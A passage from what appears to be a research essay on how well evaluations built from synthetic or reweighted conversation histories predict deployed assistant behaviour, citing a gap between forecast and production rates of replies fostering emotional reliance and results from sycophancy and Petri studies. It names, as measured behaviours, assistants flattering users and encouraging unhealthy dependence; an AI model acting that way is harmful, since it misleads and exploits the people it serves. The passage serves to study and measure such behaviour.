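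OpenAI could reweight its histories in the same way. It forecast that 10.6 of every 100,000 replies would show emotional reliance, meaning that they encourage an unhealthy dependence on the assistant, but the production rate was 32.1. If conversations about personal problems were more common in GPT-5.4's histories than in GPT-5.2's, reweighting the GPT-5.2 histories to match would raise the forecast. If the forecast barely changed, something else would have to explain most of the gap.

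In the other cases, the size of a mismatch predicted its effect poorly. Large mismatches made little detectable difference to the results in the sycophancy experiment, in the first Petri study, and when Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to play the customer. In SynAE, the set with better scores on most features gave less accurate success rates. Each comparison has weaknesses, but all are what we would expect if the measured features often explain little of the behaviour.

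The measured features likely miss some of the variation that matters because of how researchers choose them. The eight features in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* come from earlier work on simulating users. They are sensible categories for describing users, but they weren't chosen for how well they predict an assistant's behaviour.

A developer with logs could instead start from the behaviour. It could run the new model from a sample of real histories, find which features predict the behaviour, check them on a second sample, and then match the constructed states on those features. The features would differ between behaviours. In the example at the start of this section, the developer would match on length and account sharing for forgetting an instruction, but only on account sharing for mixing people up.
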